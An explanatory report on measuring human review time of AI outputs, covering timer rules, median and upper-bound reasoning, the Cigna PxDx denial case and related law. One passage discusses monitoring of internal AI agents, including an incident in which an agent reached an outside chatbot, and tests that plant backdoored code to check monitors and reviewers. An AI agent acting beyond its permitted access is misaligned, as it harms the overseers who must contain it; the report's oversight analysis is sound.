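# Measuring how long human reviewers attend to AI outputs

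## What a review-time figure can and cannot show

Human review of AI output means that a person checks what an AI system has produced, usually before it takes effect. Most commonly, a reviewer opens an item on a screen, such as a drafted letter, a recommended decision on a claim or a change to a program, and approves or rejects it. Laws and company policies rely heavily on this kind of review. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define such oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks, and they would judge it by how much the likelihood and severity of harm fall. Prevented harm is hard to count, whereas most review software already records timestamps, so organisations often cite review time as evidence that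 reviewers are really checking.

The evidence is not worthless, because checking does take time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on institutions that face a flood of AI-assisted submissions, puts the point as a constraint:

V × L ≤ C

Here V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time needed to review one output at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. Reviewing 300 items a day at five minutes each takes 25 hours. One reviewer working an eight-hour day can review about a third of them properly, and will either leave the rest or look at everything less closely. Naito presents the constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis, but cites some evidence from patent offices. After promotions that cut the hours allotted to each application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the average validity of those patents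 was lower.

Too little time can spoil a review. It is harder to tell from a recorded time whether a particular review was sound, and the answer depends on what the clock measured.

### Waiting, elapsed time, attended time and attention

Suppose an AI system finishes a draft at 9:00. A reviewer opens it at 11:00, takes an eight-minute phone call at 11:01, comes back to the draft and clicks "approve" at 11:10.

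The *waiting time* is two hours, during which nobody was examining the draft. The *elapsed time* is ten minutes, the clock time from opening to decision:

E = t(decision) − t(open)

The reviewer was present and working on the draft for about two minutes, which is the *attended time*. A timer cannot measure *attention*, the reviewer's mental engagement with the content. That engagement lasted at most two minutes, and may have lasted much less if the reviewer was still thinking about the phone call.

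How long an item waits for review has almost nothing to do with how carefully it is reviewed. Naito uses Little's law, a standard result from queueing theory, which gives the expected wait as the backlog divided by the rate at which reviewers clear it. If a team has 600 items in its queue and clears 200 a day, each item will wait about three days, whether a review takes 40 seconds or 40 minutes. "Three days from submission to approval" may therefore sound like deliberation when the item spent nearly all of that time in the queue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, accordingly lists the age of the approval queue separately from dwell time (roughly, how long a reviewer stays on an item) and approvals per hour.

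Measuring attended time takes much more judgement than measuring elapsed time, which requires only two timestamps. The software has to infer whether the reviewer is present from signals such as keystrokes, mouse movement, scrolling, tab visibility, or a heartbeat that the tool sends at fixed intervals while the reviewer still appears to be there. It then needs a rule for converting those signals into minutes.

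*Activity Frames* (Iyamu, 2026) sets out one such rule in full. Iyamu's program gives AI agents a record of what their user did on a computer. It wasn't designed to audit reviewers, but the problem is the same. The program stores a snapshot when the user acts or the screen changes, and another after roughly 30 seconds without input. It credits the time between each snapshot and the next, up to 90 seconds, but credits nothing if the gap is longer than five minutes. On Iyamu's own machine, 45% of the credited time came from intervals that ended without any input, and unbroken runs of such intervals lasted up to 42 minutes. Iyamu was reading or watching for some of that time and away from the computer for the rest, but the record can't show how much time went to each. The 45% comes from one person's work and would surely differ in a review team, but the same ambiguity would remain.

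A stricter rule, which credits only time close to a keystroke or click, undercounts instead, because it treats a reviewer who reads a long report without typing or clicking as absent. The result depends on how long a gap between inputs the analyst chooses to allow. The estimate can also exceed the time that actually passed. Iyamu's program tracks each monitor separately, so a minute with two active monitors is counted twice in the per-application totals, which happened in 27% of the captured minutes.

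### One lunch break, and what the median does about it

A reviewer with ten drafts might spend 40 seconds on each of nine and go to lunch with the tenth open on the screen, so that an hour passes between opening it and making a decision. The elapsed times total 9 × 40 + 3,600 = 3,960 seconds, and the mean is 396 seconds per draft, or just over six and a half minutes.

No draft took close to six and a half minutes to review. If the tenth got the same 40 seconds of work as the others, the reviewer spent 400 seconds on the whole set, and lunch made up about nine-tenths of the recorded total. An idle session (a review left open while the reviewer is away or busy with something else) can only add to elapsed time, so it raises the mean and makes cursory review look careful. With a two-hour lunch, the same reviewer would average 756 seconds per draft.

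The median, the middle value when the times are sorted, is 40 seconds. It stays at 40 however long lunch lasts, so it is a much better summary of a typical review in this log. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using generative models to build, defend and test software, proposes comparing median review time with the time allowed for the decision, as an indicator of whether reviewers have enough time for a competent check.

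The median corrects only for occasional idling. If a reviewer habitually opens a draft and then answers messages, five of ten drafts might stay open for 600 seconds and the other five for 40. The median is then the average of the fifth and sixth values, or 320 seconds. With a sixth idle session it rises to 600 seconds, which wrongly suggests that the reviewer reads patiently.

The median is also no use for estimating totals. If the hour on the tenth draft had been real work on a long and difficult document, the log would look the same and the median would still be 40 seconds. A manager who multiplied it by ten would budget 400 seconds for work that took 3,960. Staffing depends on the total time that items need (Naito's V × L), and rare hard items may account for most of that total. Calculating it requires knowing whether the long reviews were work or absence, which is again the problem of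 estimating attended time.

Two reviewers can have the same median review time even if one of them barely reads half the drafts. If one reviewer spends 40 seconds on each of ten drafts, and another spends five seconds on five of them and 75 seconds on the other five, both have a median of 40 seconds. Reporting the share of reviews that fall below some minimum time would show the difference. The median also doesn't adjust for the type of work, and a reviewer who gets one-paragraph replies should be faster than one who gets contracts. Someone who opens ten tabs in the morning and decides on them one by one will log long times for the later ones without having read them more closely.

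### Elapsed time as an upper bound

For all its faults elapsed time supports one firm inference. Let A be the attention, in seconds, that an item receives inside the tool between the recorded opening and the decision. Then

0 ≤ A ≤ E

A reviewer cannot attend to an item for longer than it was open, so elapsed time sets an upper limit on attended time. If an item was open for 40 seconds, the reviewer attended to it for at most 40 seconds. If it was open for an hour, the reviewer could have attended to it for the full hour, for 40 seconds, or not at all. A short elapsed time therefore rules out a long period of attention, but a long elapsed time rules out almost nothing. An accurate figure for attended time would give a tighter limit, but real estimates can be too high or too low, so only elapsed time gives a limit that holds without further assumptions.

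To use a review-time figure, an organisation needs a defensible minimum time for a proper check, which it could get by timing competent reviewers on similar items. If that minimum is five minutes, a 40-second approval did not include a proper check in the tool. The inference is weaker for rejections, because one glaring fault is enough to reject a draft and an experienced reviewer may spot it in three seconds. A reviewer has to look at the whole draft to have good reason to approve it.

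Throughput gives the same kind of bound when the software doesn't record when items are opened. A reviewer who approves 90 items in an hour has spent at most 40 seconds on each, on average. Such figures can reveal rubber-stamping, which means approving items without examining them. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications of language models, similarly distinguishes ceremonial sign-off from substantive review. It reports repeated warnings in the literature that review becomes ceremonial when reviewers are overloaded or the output reads fluently. Incentives may have the same effect. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs.

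Elapsed time is an upper bound only on attention in the tool after the recorded opening. A reviewer may have read the item the evening before, in an email or in an earlier session that the log does not link to this one, and now open it just to enter the decision. In that case, an elapsed time of five seconds is consistent with honest work.

If a reviewer reads source documents in another window while the item stays open in the review tool, elapsed time includes those minutes, but an estimate of attended time based on the visible tab excludes them. Both figures miss the work if the reviewer checks the sources before opening the item. Phone calls, conversations and work on paper also go undetected. They appear as gaps in Iyamu's records, and the format requires anyone who uses the data to treat a gap as unknown, never as inactivity.

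Batch approval can also distort individual review times. A reviewer may read twenty short items in a list over ten minutes, tick them all and press "approve" once. Depending on how the software logs the click, the record will show twenty reviews of zero seconds or twenty reviews of ten minutes, when the true average was at most 30 seconds. The upper bound still applies to the batch as a whole if the software recorded when the list appeared.

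Given these cases, a very short review time is a reason to ask how the reviewer worked, and it can still be a problem. Most of these cases leave other records, such as access logs for the source documents. If an organisation cannot produce any, the short time is strong evidence that nobody did the check.

A long review time does not show that the reviewer checked the item, even if they were looking at it the whole time. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without seeking or weighing other evidence. A reviewer subject to it may read all of an AI-written summary and approve it without opening the record it summarises.

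The vigilance decrement is the decline in detecting rare signals over a period of monitoring. A reviewer who has passed two hundred correct items may spend as long on the next one as on the first but be more likely to miss an error in it.

### Where the delay itself does harm

Total clock time, including idle time, is the right measure for some purposes, although this report has so far treated idle time as contamination. The clearest case is a process that keeps doing damage until someone stops it.

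*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, proposes a measure of this kind called "time-to-review-and-patch". Leading AI companies now use large numbers of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, in their internal research. Automated monitors flag suspicious behaviour, and staff handle some of the flags. The measure is the total time from an agent's action to its mitigation, split into three lags: from the action to the flag, from the flag to the start of human review, and from review to mitigation. The total counts all elapsed time, including waiting, and the split shows where the delay arose.

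The report illustrates the lags with an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent reached an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, the flag waited three minutes in the queue for a reviewer, and the run ended 2.5 hours after the review began. The total was at most about 2 hours 48 minutes, and nearly nine-tenths of it came after the review began. Staff may have spent that time investigating carefully or looking for someone with the authority to stop the run, but the difference doesn't matter for this measure. Pistillo and colleagues argue that agents work at machine speed and can take further harmful actions until a person intervenes, so an hour when the reviewer is at lunch exposes the company to as much risk as an hour of close study. A measure that counted only attended time would leave out the hour at lunch and understate the risk.

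They also want governments to watch for a sudden increase in this time, which would suggest that flags are arriving faster than people can deal with them. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and staff handled 50 a week, the backlog would take 100 weeks to clear. Anthropic says its staff review roughly 50 a week after automated filtering, but that is not a measure of the most they could review, and the report acknowledges that reviewers could probably speed up in an emergency. The 100-week figure is therefore best read as an illustration. It still seems right to worry that flags can multiply overnight, faster than trained reviewers can be added.

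Fast review is not evidence of good review. A reviewer who dismissed every flag as a false alarm would keep the queue short but leave real problems unaddressed. The report therefore pairs the timing with a test in which the company plants known flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and measures the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Companies have begun to test their monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review the monitors' flags.

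## Cigna's claim denials: when review time is too short

The best-known example of an implausibly short review comes from American health insurance. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation by Patrick Rucker and colleagues. It reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The investigation drew on internal documents and interviews with former staff.

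Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", first checked certain claims against a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which Cigna considered each one necessary. If the codes on a claim matched the list, the software paid it automatically. If they didn't, the claim went to a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff, who could sign denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor told reporters.

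PxDx applies fixed rules and does not learn from data. The reporters call it an algorithm and Cigna objects even to that word, but both describe software that looks up pairs of codes. The case is still relevant to AI because the doctors were in the same position as anyone who approves a machine's recommendations.

### How firm the 1.2 seconds is

ProPublica attributes the average of 1.2 seconds per claim to Cigna's documents, but doesn't say whether software timed each review or someone divided a total by the number of claims. If software timed each review, Cigna should be able to show how the times varied. If someone divided a total, the doctors spent less than 1.2 seconds per claim if the total included idle time, and more if it left out work done outside the tool.

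A per-item average is harder to interpret when doctors sign off on claims in batches. A doctor who looks at a list of 50 claims for one minute and signs off on them all with one click averages 1.2 seconds per claim, whether the minute was spread evenly across the list or 50 seconds of it went to one unusual claim. The former doctor's ten seconds for 50 claims works out to 0.2 seconds each, a sixth of the reported average, so practice may have varied or the two figures may measure different things.

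If the mean review time was 1.2 seconds, that still limits how many claims can have received a proper look. By Markov's inequality, the share of claims that got at least m seconds cannot exceed 1.2/m, so at most 2% can have got a full minute. That would be 6,000 claims out of 300,000, and only if the doctors spent no time on the other 294,000.

The same article allows a rough check on review time without the 1.2-second figure. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards of the PxDx cases they had handled, and one director had 121,000 denials in January and February 2022. Those months had about 40 working days, so a doctor who worked eight hours a day and did nothing else would have had 1,152,000 seconds, or 9.5 seconds per claim. On the same schedule, two colleagues with more than 80,000 and more than 63,000 denials had at most about 14 and 18 seconds per claim. Even working around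 the clock for all 59 days, the first director would have had only 42 seconds per claim.

Former Cigna doctors told the reporters that the scorecard figures were total denials, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about them. If the counts are right, the argument that reviews were hurried holds even if the 1.2-second figure is several times too low.

### The minimum-reading-time test

One way to estimate the minimum time for a proper check is to add the time needed to open the file to the time needed to read it:

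m = s + 60w / r

Here m is the minimum time in seconds, s is the time to open the file, w is the number of words the reviewer has to read, and r is the reading speed in words per minute. If the recorded time is below m, the reviewer cannot have read those words during the recorded review.

The psychologist Marc Brysbaert reviewed 190 studies in *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?* (2019) and put the average silent reading speed for English non-fiction at 238 words per minute. At that speed, a person reads slightly less than five words in 1.2 seconds and takes about 76 seconds to read a 300-word page of clinical notes. Doctors skim and know where to look, but one who got through the page at three times the average speed would still need 25 seconds, about 21 times the reported average of 1.2 seconds.

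Regulators told ProPublica that they expect medical directors to examine patient records, review coverage policies and use their expertise. For nearly all of the 300,000 claims, the doctors cannot have done that in the time reported. This is true whatever the precise value of m, because opening and reading a patient's file takes far longer than 1.2 seconds by any believable estimate.

A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure, and its strength depends on how easily a careless reviewer can pass. Suppose all careful reviewers pass a 60-second test, and so do nine in ten careless ones, because they leave claims open while doing other things. A pass then multiplies the odds that a reviewer is careful by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1.

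The estimate of m also depends on what the reviewer has to read, and on that point Cigna has a serious reply.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna (2023) responded to the article in a press release that July and gave a fuller account on its website. According to Cigna, PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D screenings, that its policies cover only for specific diagnoses. More than 200 diagnosis codes qualify for vitamin D tests alone. The software automatically approves 94% of the claims it checks, and PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims. It says nobody goes without care because of the check, which happens after treatment. Most patients pay nothing extra, since doctors in Cigna's network should not bill them for a denied claim. A doctor's office can also appeal or resubmit the claim with a corrected code. Cigna adds that Medicare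 denies wrongly coded claims in a similar way, without giving the physician a chance to discuss the decision with another doctor.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their positions, Cigna called the 1.2-second allegation inaccurate and said it would not support the plaintiffs' claims even if it were true. Cigna said medical directors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information on the claim before approving a denial, and could do so efficiently because the policies already incorporated the scientific literature. It did not give its own figure for how long the reviews took.

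The best defense of such short reviews is that the doctors were answering a narrow question. If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, and the claim lists none of them, someone who knows the policy can see the mismatch without the patient's history. Codes are also quicker to read than sentences. A doctor reviewing a list of 50 vitamin D claims might conceivably read each code in 1.2 seconds. Ten seconds for the whole list is much harder to defend, because it leaves 0.2 seconds per claim, which is less than the average reader needs for one word.

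Several of Cigna's other points are about the number of denials or the harm they do, and have no bearing on how carefully the doctors reviewed the claims. The software paid 94% of claims without a doctor's decision, and the 1.2 seconds refers to the claims that doctors denied.

Faster payment was also probably not always the purpose. According to a 2014 company presentation obtained by ProPublica, Cigna was then paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. Officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would result in more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and Cigna added it. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, told the reporters that the list let the company cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny.

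If the doctor's signature certified that a treatment was medically unnecessary, the doctor needed to know something about the patient. A glance at the codes was enough only to confirm that they didn't match, which the software had already checked. ProPublica's article opens with the case of Nick van Terheyden, whose doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a test. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. One case can't show how often PxDx denials were wrong, but this one shows that a denial based on codes can be overturned once someone reads the file. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of patients would appeal,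 so few would get that far.

### The lawsuit so far

HealthLeaders reported that the article prompted an investigation by the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The article also prompted two proposed class actions. Policyholders filed *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* in California in July 2023, and others filed *Snyder v. Cigna* in Connecticut that November.

The most important ruling in the California case is Judge Dale Drozd's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 31 March 2025). Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified terms in their plans that entitled them to the money. He also found that three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge PxDx, because a Cigna medical officer had sworn that the company did not use it on their claims and they had offered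 no evidence to the contrary.

But Drozd allowed a claim for breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to administer a plan in its members' interests. The plaintiffs said that their plans promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity. Cigna argued that its doctors' use of PxDx satisfied that promise. Drozd replied that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so Drozd did not find that Cigna's doctors had worked this way. His reasoning depended on who made the decision rather than on the 1.2-second review time, so a doctor who left the decision to the software would have failed his test even after spending an hour on the claim.

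Cigna (2025) answered the complaint in May 2025, denying that PxDx is an algorithm and denying the whole paragraph that contained the 1.2-second allegation. One of the three remaining plaintiffs left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, the parties reported in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

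*Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that Cigna members asked a California federal court on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of three million people. The court and the timing suggest that this is the same case. None of these rulings establishes how long the doctors spent on a claim or how the average was calculated. The documents and testimony that Cigna has now provided may show both.

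### What the law asks of a human reviewer

Legislators in the US and Europe have tried to prevent the kind of sign-off the plaintiffs allege. Their rules describe what a reviewer must do or be able to do, but contain little about how long a review should take.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of automation bias. For certain uses of biometric identification, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The article does not set a minimum review time.

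These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. PxDx would probably fall outside the Act, whose recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people.

EU data-protection law has dealt with token review for longer. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a person who changes nothing. In 2018 guidelines, Europe's data-protection authorities said that such a person doesn't count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, also argued in a 2025 paper on human oversight of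 automated decisions that adding a person is not enough.

American states have written rules specifically for health insurers. California already allowed only a licensed physician, or another qualified professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary. Since January 2025 its statute has also barred insurers from leaving that decision to "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", which is broad enough that Cigna's objection to the word "algorithm" doesn't matter. The statute's time limits are maximums, meant to stop insurers from keeping patients waiting.

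Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, addresses the conduct at issue in the Cigna case more directly. It requires a medical director to review each denial based on medical necessity individually, to exercise independent medical judgement, and not to rely solely on a recommendation from another source. A doctor who signs 50 denials because software put them on a list would have trouble meeting any of those conditions. However, state insurance laws like this generally do not cover employers that pay their workers' claims themselves, as many large US employers do.

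Under rules like Arizona's, review time matters as evidence because an insurer that claims individual review has to explain how a doctor managed it in 1.2 seconds. Maryland's insurance regulator similarly told ProPublica that directors would find it difficult to comply with state law if they were truly rubber-stamping the software's output. A longer review time would not by itself show compliance.

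### Why not require 60 seconds?

A regulator could set a minimum review time, for instance by requiring review software to disable the "deny" button for the first 60 seconds. The rule would be easy to enforce, and it would have made Cigna's reported pace impossible for a doctor handling one claim at a time. Issuing 300,000 denials takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each but 5,000 hours at 60 seconds each, or about 16 doctors working full time for two months. Muney told ProPublica that manual review of every denial would have required hiring many more medical directors, so a rule that made denials expensive might at least discourage an insurer from issuing them in bulk.

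Some claims take much longer to review than others. A doctor needs less than a minute to notice that a claim for a chemical peel lists no diagnosis. But an average reader covers 238 words a minute, so a ten-page hospital record of 3,000 words takes nearly 13 minutes to read. If a single minimum review time is set low enough for the easy claims, it allows reviews of the hard ones that are far too brief, and raising it to suit the hard claims wastes most of the doctors' day.

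Reviewers can also let time pass without reading. A doctor could open 50 claims in 50 browser tabs, do something else for a minute and then deny them all. Each claim would show at least 60 seconds of elapsed time, although the doctor had waited only one minute in total, or 1.2 seconds per claim. Software could allow only one open claim at a time, but the doctor could still look at a phone for a minute between clicks. People who are paid or ranked by volume have an incentive to find such methods, and Cigna's monthly scorecards tracked how many PxDx cases each doctor had cleared.

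Worse, a mandatory minimum review time makes careless reviews harder for an auditor to detect. A three-second denial would otherwise stand out in the log, but under a one-minute minimum the careless reviewer records 61 seconds, the same as a colleague who has checked a simple claim properly.

A minimum review time is more useful for choosing which reviews to audit than for disabling the button until the time has passed. The organisation can set a minimum for each type of case, low enough that honest experts rarely fall below it, and look into the reviews that do. It should not rank or reward reviewers by this measure, or they will start leaving claims open to add time. For reviews that meet the minimum, the auditor needs other evidence, such as whether the reviewer opened the patient's record, how often they overrule the software, and whether they catch errors planted among the claims.

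## Timers in data-labelling tools: detecting an idle reviewer

Software can detect some of the reviewers who open an item and then do something else. Several vendors of data-labelling tools publish the rules their timers use to do this. People use these tools to tag the images, text or recordings that developers train AI models on, often starting from tags that a model has proposed, and a second person then accepts or rejects the result. The vendors designed the timers more for managing and paying workers than for auditing reviews. V7 presents its timer as a way to measure workforce efficiency, and HumanSignal, which makes Label Studio, suggests using its timer's figures to calculate contractors' pay.

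### What three tools count

Ango Hub, a labelling platform from iMerit, divides a visit into active and idle time. According to iMerit's *Idle Time Detection & Time Tracking*, the timer starts when a task loads and stays active as long as the editor detects mouse movement, clicks, typing, scrolling or touch. By default, it switches to idle after 300 seconds without input. Project managers can set this cut-off between 5 and 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours).

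The timer counts the wait before the cut-off as active time. With a five-second cut-off, someone who works for 10 seconds, does nothing for 30 and works for another 10 gets 25 seconds active and 25 idle. If they spend the 30 seconds in another browser tab, they get 20 active and 30 idle, because switching tabs normally starts idle time at once. Switching to another application while the task stays visible has the same effect as sitting still.

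Ango AI's *Idle Time Detection & Time Tracking*, an older version of the documentation, describes a third category besides active and idle time. It was called blur, and it measured how long the task's tab was in the background. All blur time also counted as idle, so a 50-second visit with the tab in the background for 30 seconds was recorded as 20 seconds of active time, 30 of blur and 30 of idle, which add up to 80. Ango Hub no longer displays blur.

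Ango Hub discards the time from a visit that ends without a save, a submission or a skip. If a reviewer reads a task for ten minutes, closes it to ask a colleague something, then reopens it and accepts it within five seconds, Ango Hub records only the five seconds. An auditor who finds a very short review should first rule out an earlier, discarded visit. Exports give active time in milliseconds and include idle time only if the user asks for it. Idle time is worth including because adding it to active time gives roughly the elapsed time of the saved visits.

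V7 stops its timer when the annotator changes tabs, pauses it by hand or goes 60 seconds without an action. Scrolling, zooming, commenting and watching a video count as actions. The documentation doesn't specify whether the total includes the 60 seconds before the pause. According to an earlier V7 page, *How Annotation time is recorded*, the tool recorded time only once the annotator created an annotation or sent the file to the next stage, so someone who opened a file, looked at it and left added no time.

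Label Studio includes idle time in an annotator's "lead time", which HumanSignal's *Member performance dashboard* defines as all the time from opening a task to clicking "Submit" or "Update", added up across sessions. The dashboard total excludes skipped tasks and drafts that the annotator never submitted. In exports the figure appears as `lead_time`, which HumanSignal describes only as the time in seconds "to label the task", so it is easy to mistake for working time. In a forum thread, *Importing labels for time series and video*, a user posted an annotation with a lead time of 67,469.847 seconds, or about 18.7 hours. The user didn't explain the figure, but a task left open overnight would produce one like it.

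Label Studio's cloud service has had a separate timer for reviewers since 25 September 2025. It runs from when a reviewer opens an annotation until they act on it or move away, and includes idle time while the window is in focus.

Suppose a reviewer scrolls through an item for 60 seconds, takes a break, then scrolls for another 30 seconds and accepts or submits it. The table shows how many seconds each timer would record under its default settings, depending on how the reviewer spent the break.

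| | Four-minute phone call, item on screen | Four minutes in another browser tab | One-hour lunch, item on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 330 | 330 | 3,690 |
| Ango Hub, active time | 330 | 90 | 390 |
| V7 | 90 or 150 | 90 | 90 or 150 |
| Label Studio, lead time | 330 | 330 | 3,690 |
| Label Studio, review time | 330 | probably 90 | 3,690 |

The person worked for 90 seconds in each case, so V7's figure is the closest. But if they had spent the four minutes of the phone call reading the item without using the mouse or keyboard, the input log would be the same, Ango Hub's 330 seconds would be correct, and V7's figure would be much too low.

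Vendors use the word "idle" differently. Intercom's *Adjusted Average Handling Time (AAHT) [beta]* describes a measure for customer-support teams that removes "idle time", but the idle time in its example is the 40 minutes a conversation waits before the assigned worker first views it. If the worker opens the conversation and then moves to another tab, the clock keeps running, and Intercom asks staff to close or snooze conversations when they step away.

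### How a heartbeat works

Ango Hub sends durations to the server only when someone saves, skips or submits a task or decides on a review, so it loses visits that end without one of these actions. A page can instead send a signal, called a heartbeat, at fixed intervals for as long as it is open. Web publishers use heartbeats because many visits have no recorded end. A reader who leaves a tab open never triggers an exit event, and Parse.ly, which sells audience statistics to publishers, says 30–70% of an audience views only one page.

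In a review tool, the browser records the time of the latest key press, click, scroll or mouse movement and checks whether the tab is visible. Every h seconds, a timer prompts the page to send the server a beat, a short message that identifies the item and reviewer and flags whether the reviewer appears active. For each active beat, the server adds h seconds to the reviewer's time on that item. If several beats in a row fail to arrive, the server ends the session.

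```
# in the browser
h = 15            # seconds between beats
cutoff = 60       # idle cut-off, in seconds
last_input = now()

on key press, click, scroll or mouse movement:
    last_input = now()

every h seconds:
    active = tab_visible() and (now() - last_input <= cutoff)
    send(item, reviewer, active)

# on the server
on each beat:
    last_beat[item, reviewer] = now()
    if active:
        attended[item, reviewer] += h

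if now() - last_beat[item, reviewer] > 3 * h:
    end the session
```

The estimate is then

attended time = h × number of active beats

For example, a reviewer might open an item, scroll for two minutes and leave it on the screen, then return at 10:05 on the session clock, scroll for 30 more seconds and approve it. The reviewer still counts as active for a minute after the last scroll, so the server receives 12 active beats from the first stretch. It receives two from the second. At 15 seconds per beat, the recorded time is 210 seconds, compared with 150 seconds of actual work and 635 seconds of elapsed time.

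Each heartbeat needs the active flag, because without it the heartbeat shows only that the page is open, which is no better than elapsed time. Google's *Measure sessions and user engagement* advises website owners not to send such signals to its analytics service, because they create "zombie sessions" that continue after the visitor has walked away.

The news-analytics company Chartbeat wanted publishers to sell advertising by the time readers spent with it, so its way of counting that time had to convince people with money at stake. In Chartbeat's *Opening Up Our Measurement Process*, Josh Schwartz explains that the company's code checks every second whether the page is in the active tab and whether the reader has used the mouse or keyboard in the last five seconds. If both are true, it adds one second to the reader's "engaged time". The page sends data to Chartbeat every 15 seconds, and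 less often once the reader goes idle.

An early version credited the reader with the full 15 seconds if there had been any input since the last report, and with nothing otherwise. A reader who touched the mouse just before a report got 15 seconds for an instant of activity. The short program above has a milder form of this fault because it applies the flag's value at each beat to the whole interval before it.

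Chartbeat based its five-second rule on experiments with human subjects. Schwartz calls the rule an approximation and concedes that someone could stare at a screen for a minute without touching anything. Optimizely's *Measure average attention time, engagement rate, and scroll depth* cites Chartbeat for the much stronger claim that people who were inactive for more than five seconds were not looking at the screen. An organisation that applies the rule to reviewers should treat it as an approximation, as Schwartz does, and test it on its own documents, since people may scroll much more often when reading a news story than when reading a contract.

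### Errors in the count, and their repairs

Counting in steps of h matters most for short reviews, which are the ones an auditor cares about. If the timer starts when the item opens and h is 15, a 40-second review gets two beats and is recorded as 30 seconds, while a 14-second review is recorded as zero. The average loss is about half a step, or 7.5 seconds per item, which adds up to about an hour over 500 items. If the timer runs regardless of when items open, the totals are right on average but individual times are nearly meaningless. A 10-second review then has a two-in-three chance of being on screen when a beat goes out and being recorded as 15 seconds. Counting every second in the browser, as Chartbeat does, removes most of the problem.

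The seconds after the last heartbeat have to be sent separately. Chartbeat tries to send a final report as the reader leaves the page, but it captures the final state only 68% of the time, according to Chartbeat's *Engagement Tracking*. This is easier in a review tool because most reviews end when the reviewer clicks "approve" or "reject", and the page can send the remaining seconds with the decision.

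A larger error comes from the time that the software still counts as active after the reviewer has left. With a 60-second cut-off, 20 departures in a day add 20 minutes to the recorded active time. With Ango Hub's default cut-off of 300 seconds, they add 100 minutes if each absence outlasts the cut-off and the task stays visible.

The usual repair is backdating. Once the cut-off passes, the software moves the end of the active period back to the last input. In the example above, it would remove the four beats sent during the minute after the reviewer left, and the total would fall from 210 seconds to the correct 150. If g is the gap between two inputs and c is the cut-off, the two rules credit the following:

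without backdating: min(g, c)

with backdating: g if g ≤ c, otherwise 0

Backdating removes real work if the reviewer was reading. A person who reads a page for 70 seconds without touching anything gets 60 seconds under the first rule and none under the second. Iyamu's program combines the two rules by capping the credit for shorter gaps and giving none for long ones. Under any of these rules, the choice of c can change the total a great deal.

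Timers can overstate a reviewer's hours when items are open in separate tabs. If a reviewer switches between two items every 30 seconds and the idle cut-off is 60 seconds, both timers keep running, and an hour of work is recorded as two. Working on several tasks at once is common on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2017) found that 61.1% of workers had worked on two or more tasks at once, although 70% of the tasks did not overlap with another. Accounting for the overlap raised its estimates of average hourly pay. A review server can avoid double counting by crediting a reviewer's time only to the item that received the latest input.

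Browsers also slow down timers in hidden tabs to save power. According to Google, Chrome has run many of these timers only once a minute after a tab has been hidden for five minutes since version 88, released in January 2021, with exceptions such as pages that play sound. A 15-second heartbeat then arrives every 60 seconds, and the server in the example would end the session after 45 seconds. Measurements of attended time should stay accurate, because a hidden tab sends inactive heartbeats anyway, but a program that measures idle time by counting ticks will record only about a quarter of it. Google recommends listening for events instead of checking repeatedly. The browser sends an event when a tab becomes hidden or visible, so the program can record the clock time of each change and subtract. It needs a limit on how much time it counts between events, because otherwise a laptop that sleeps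 overnight may add the whole night to a review.

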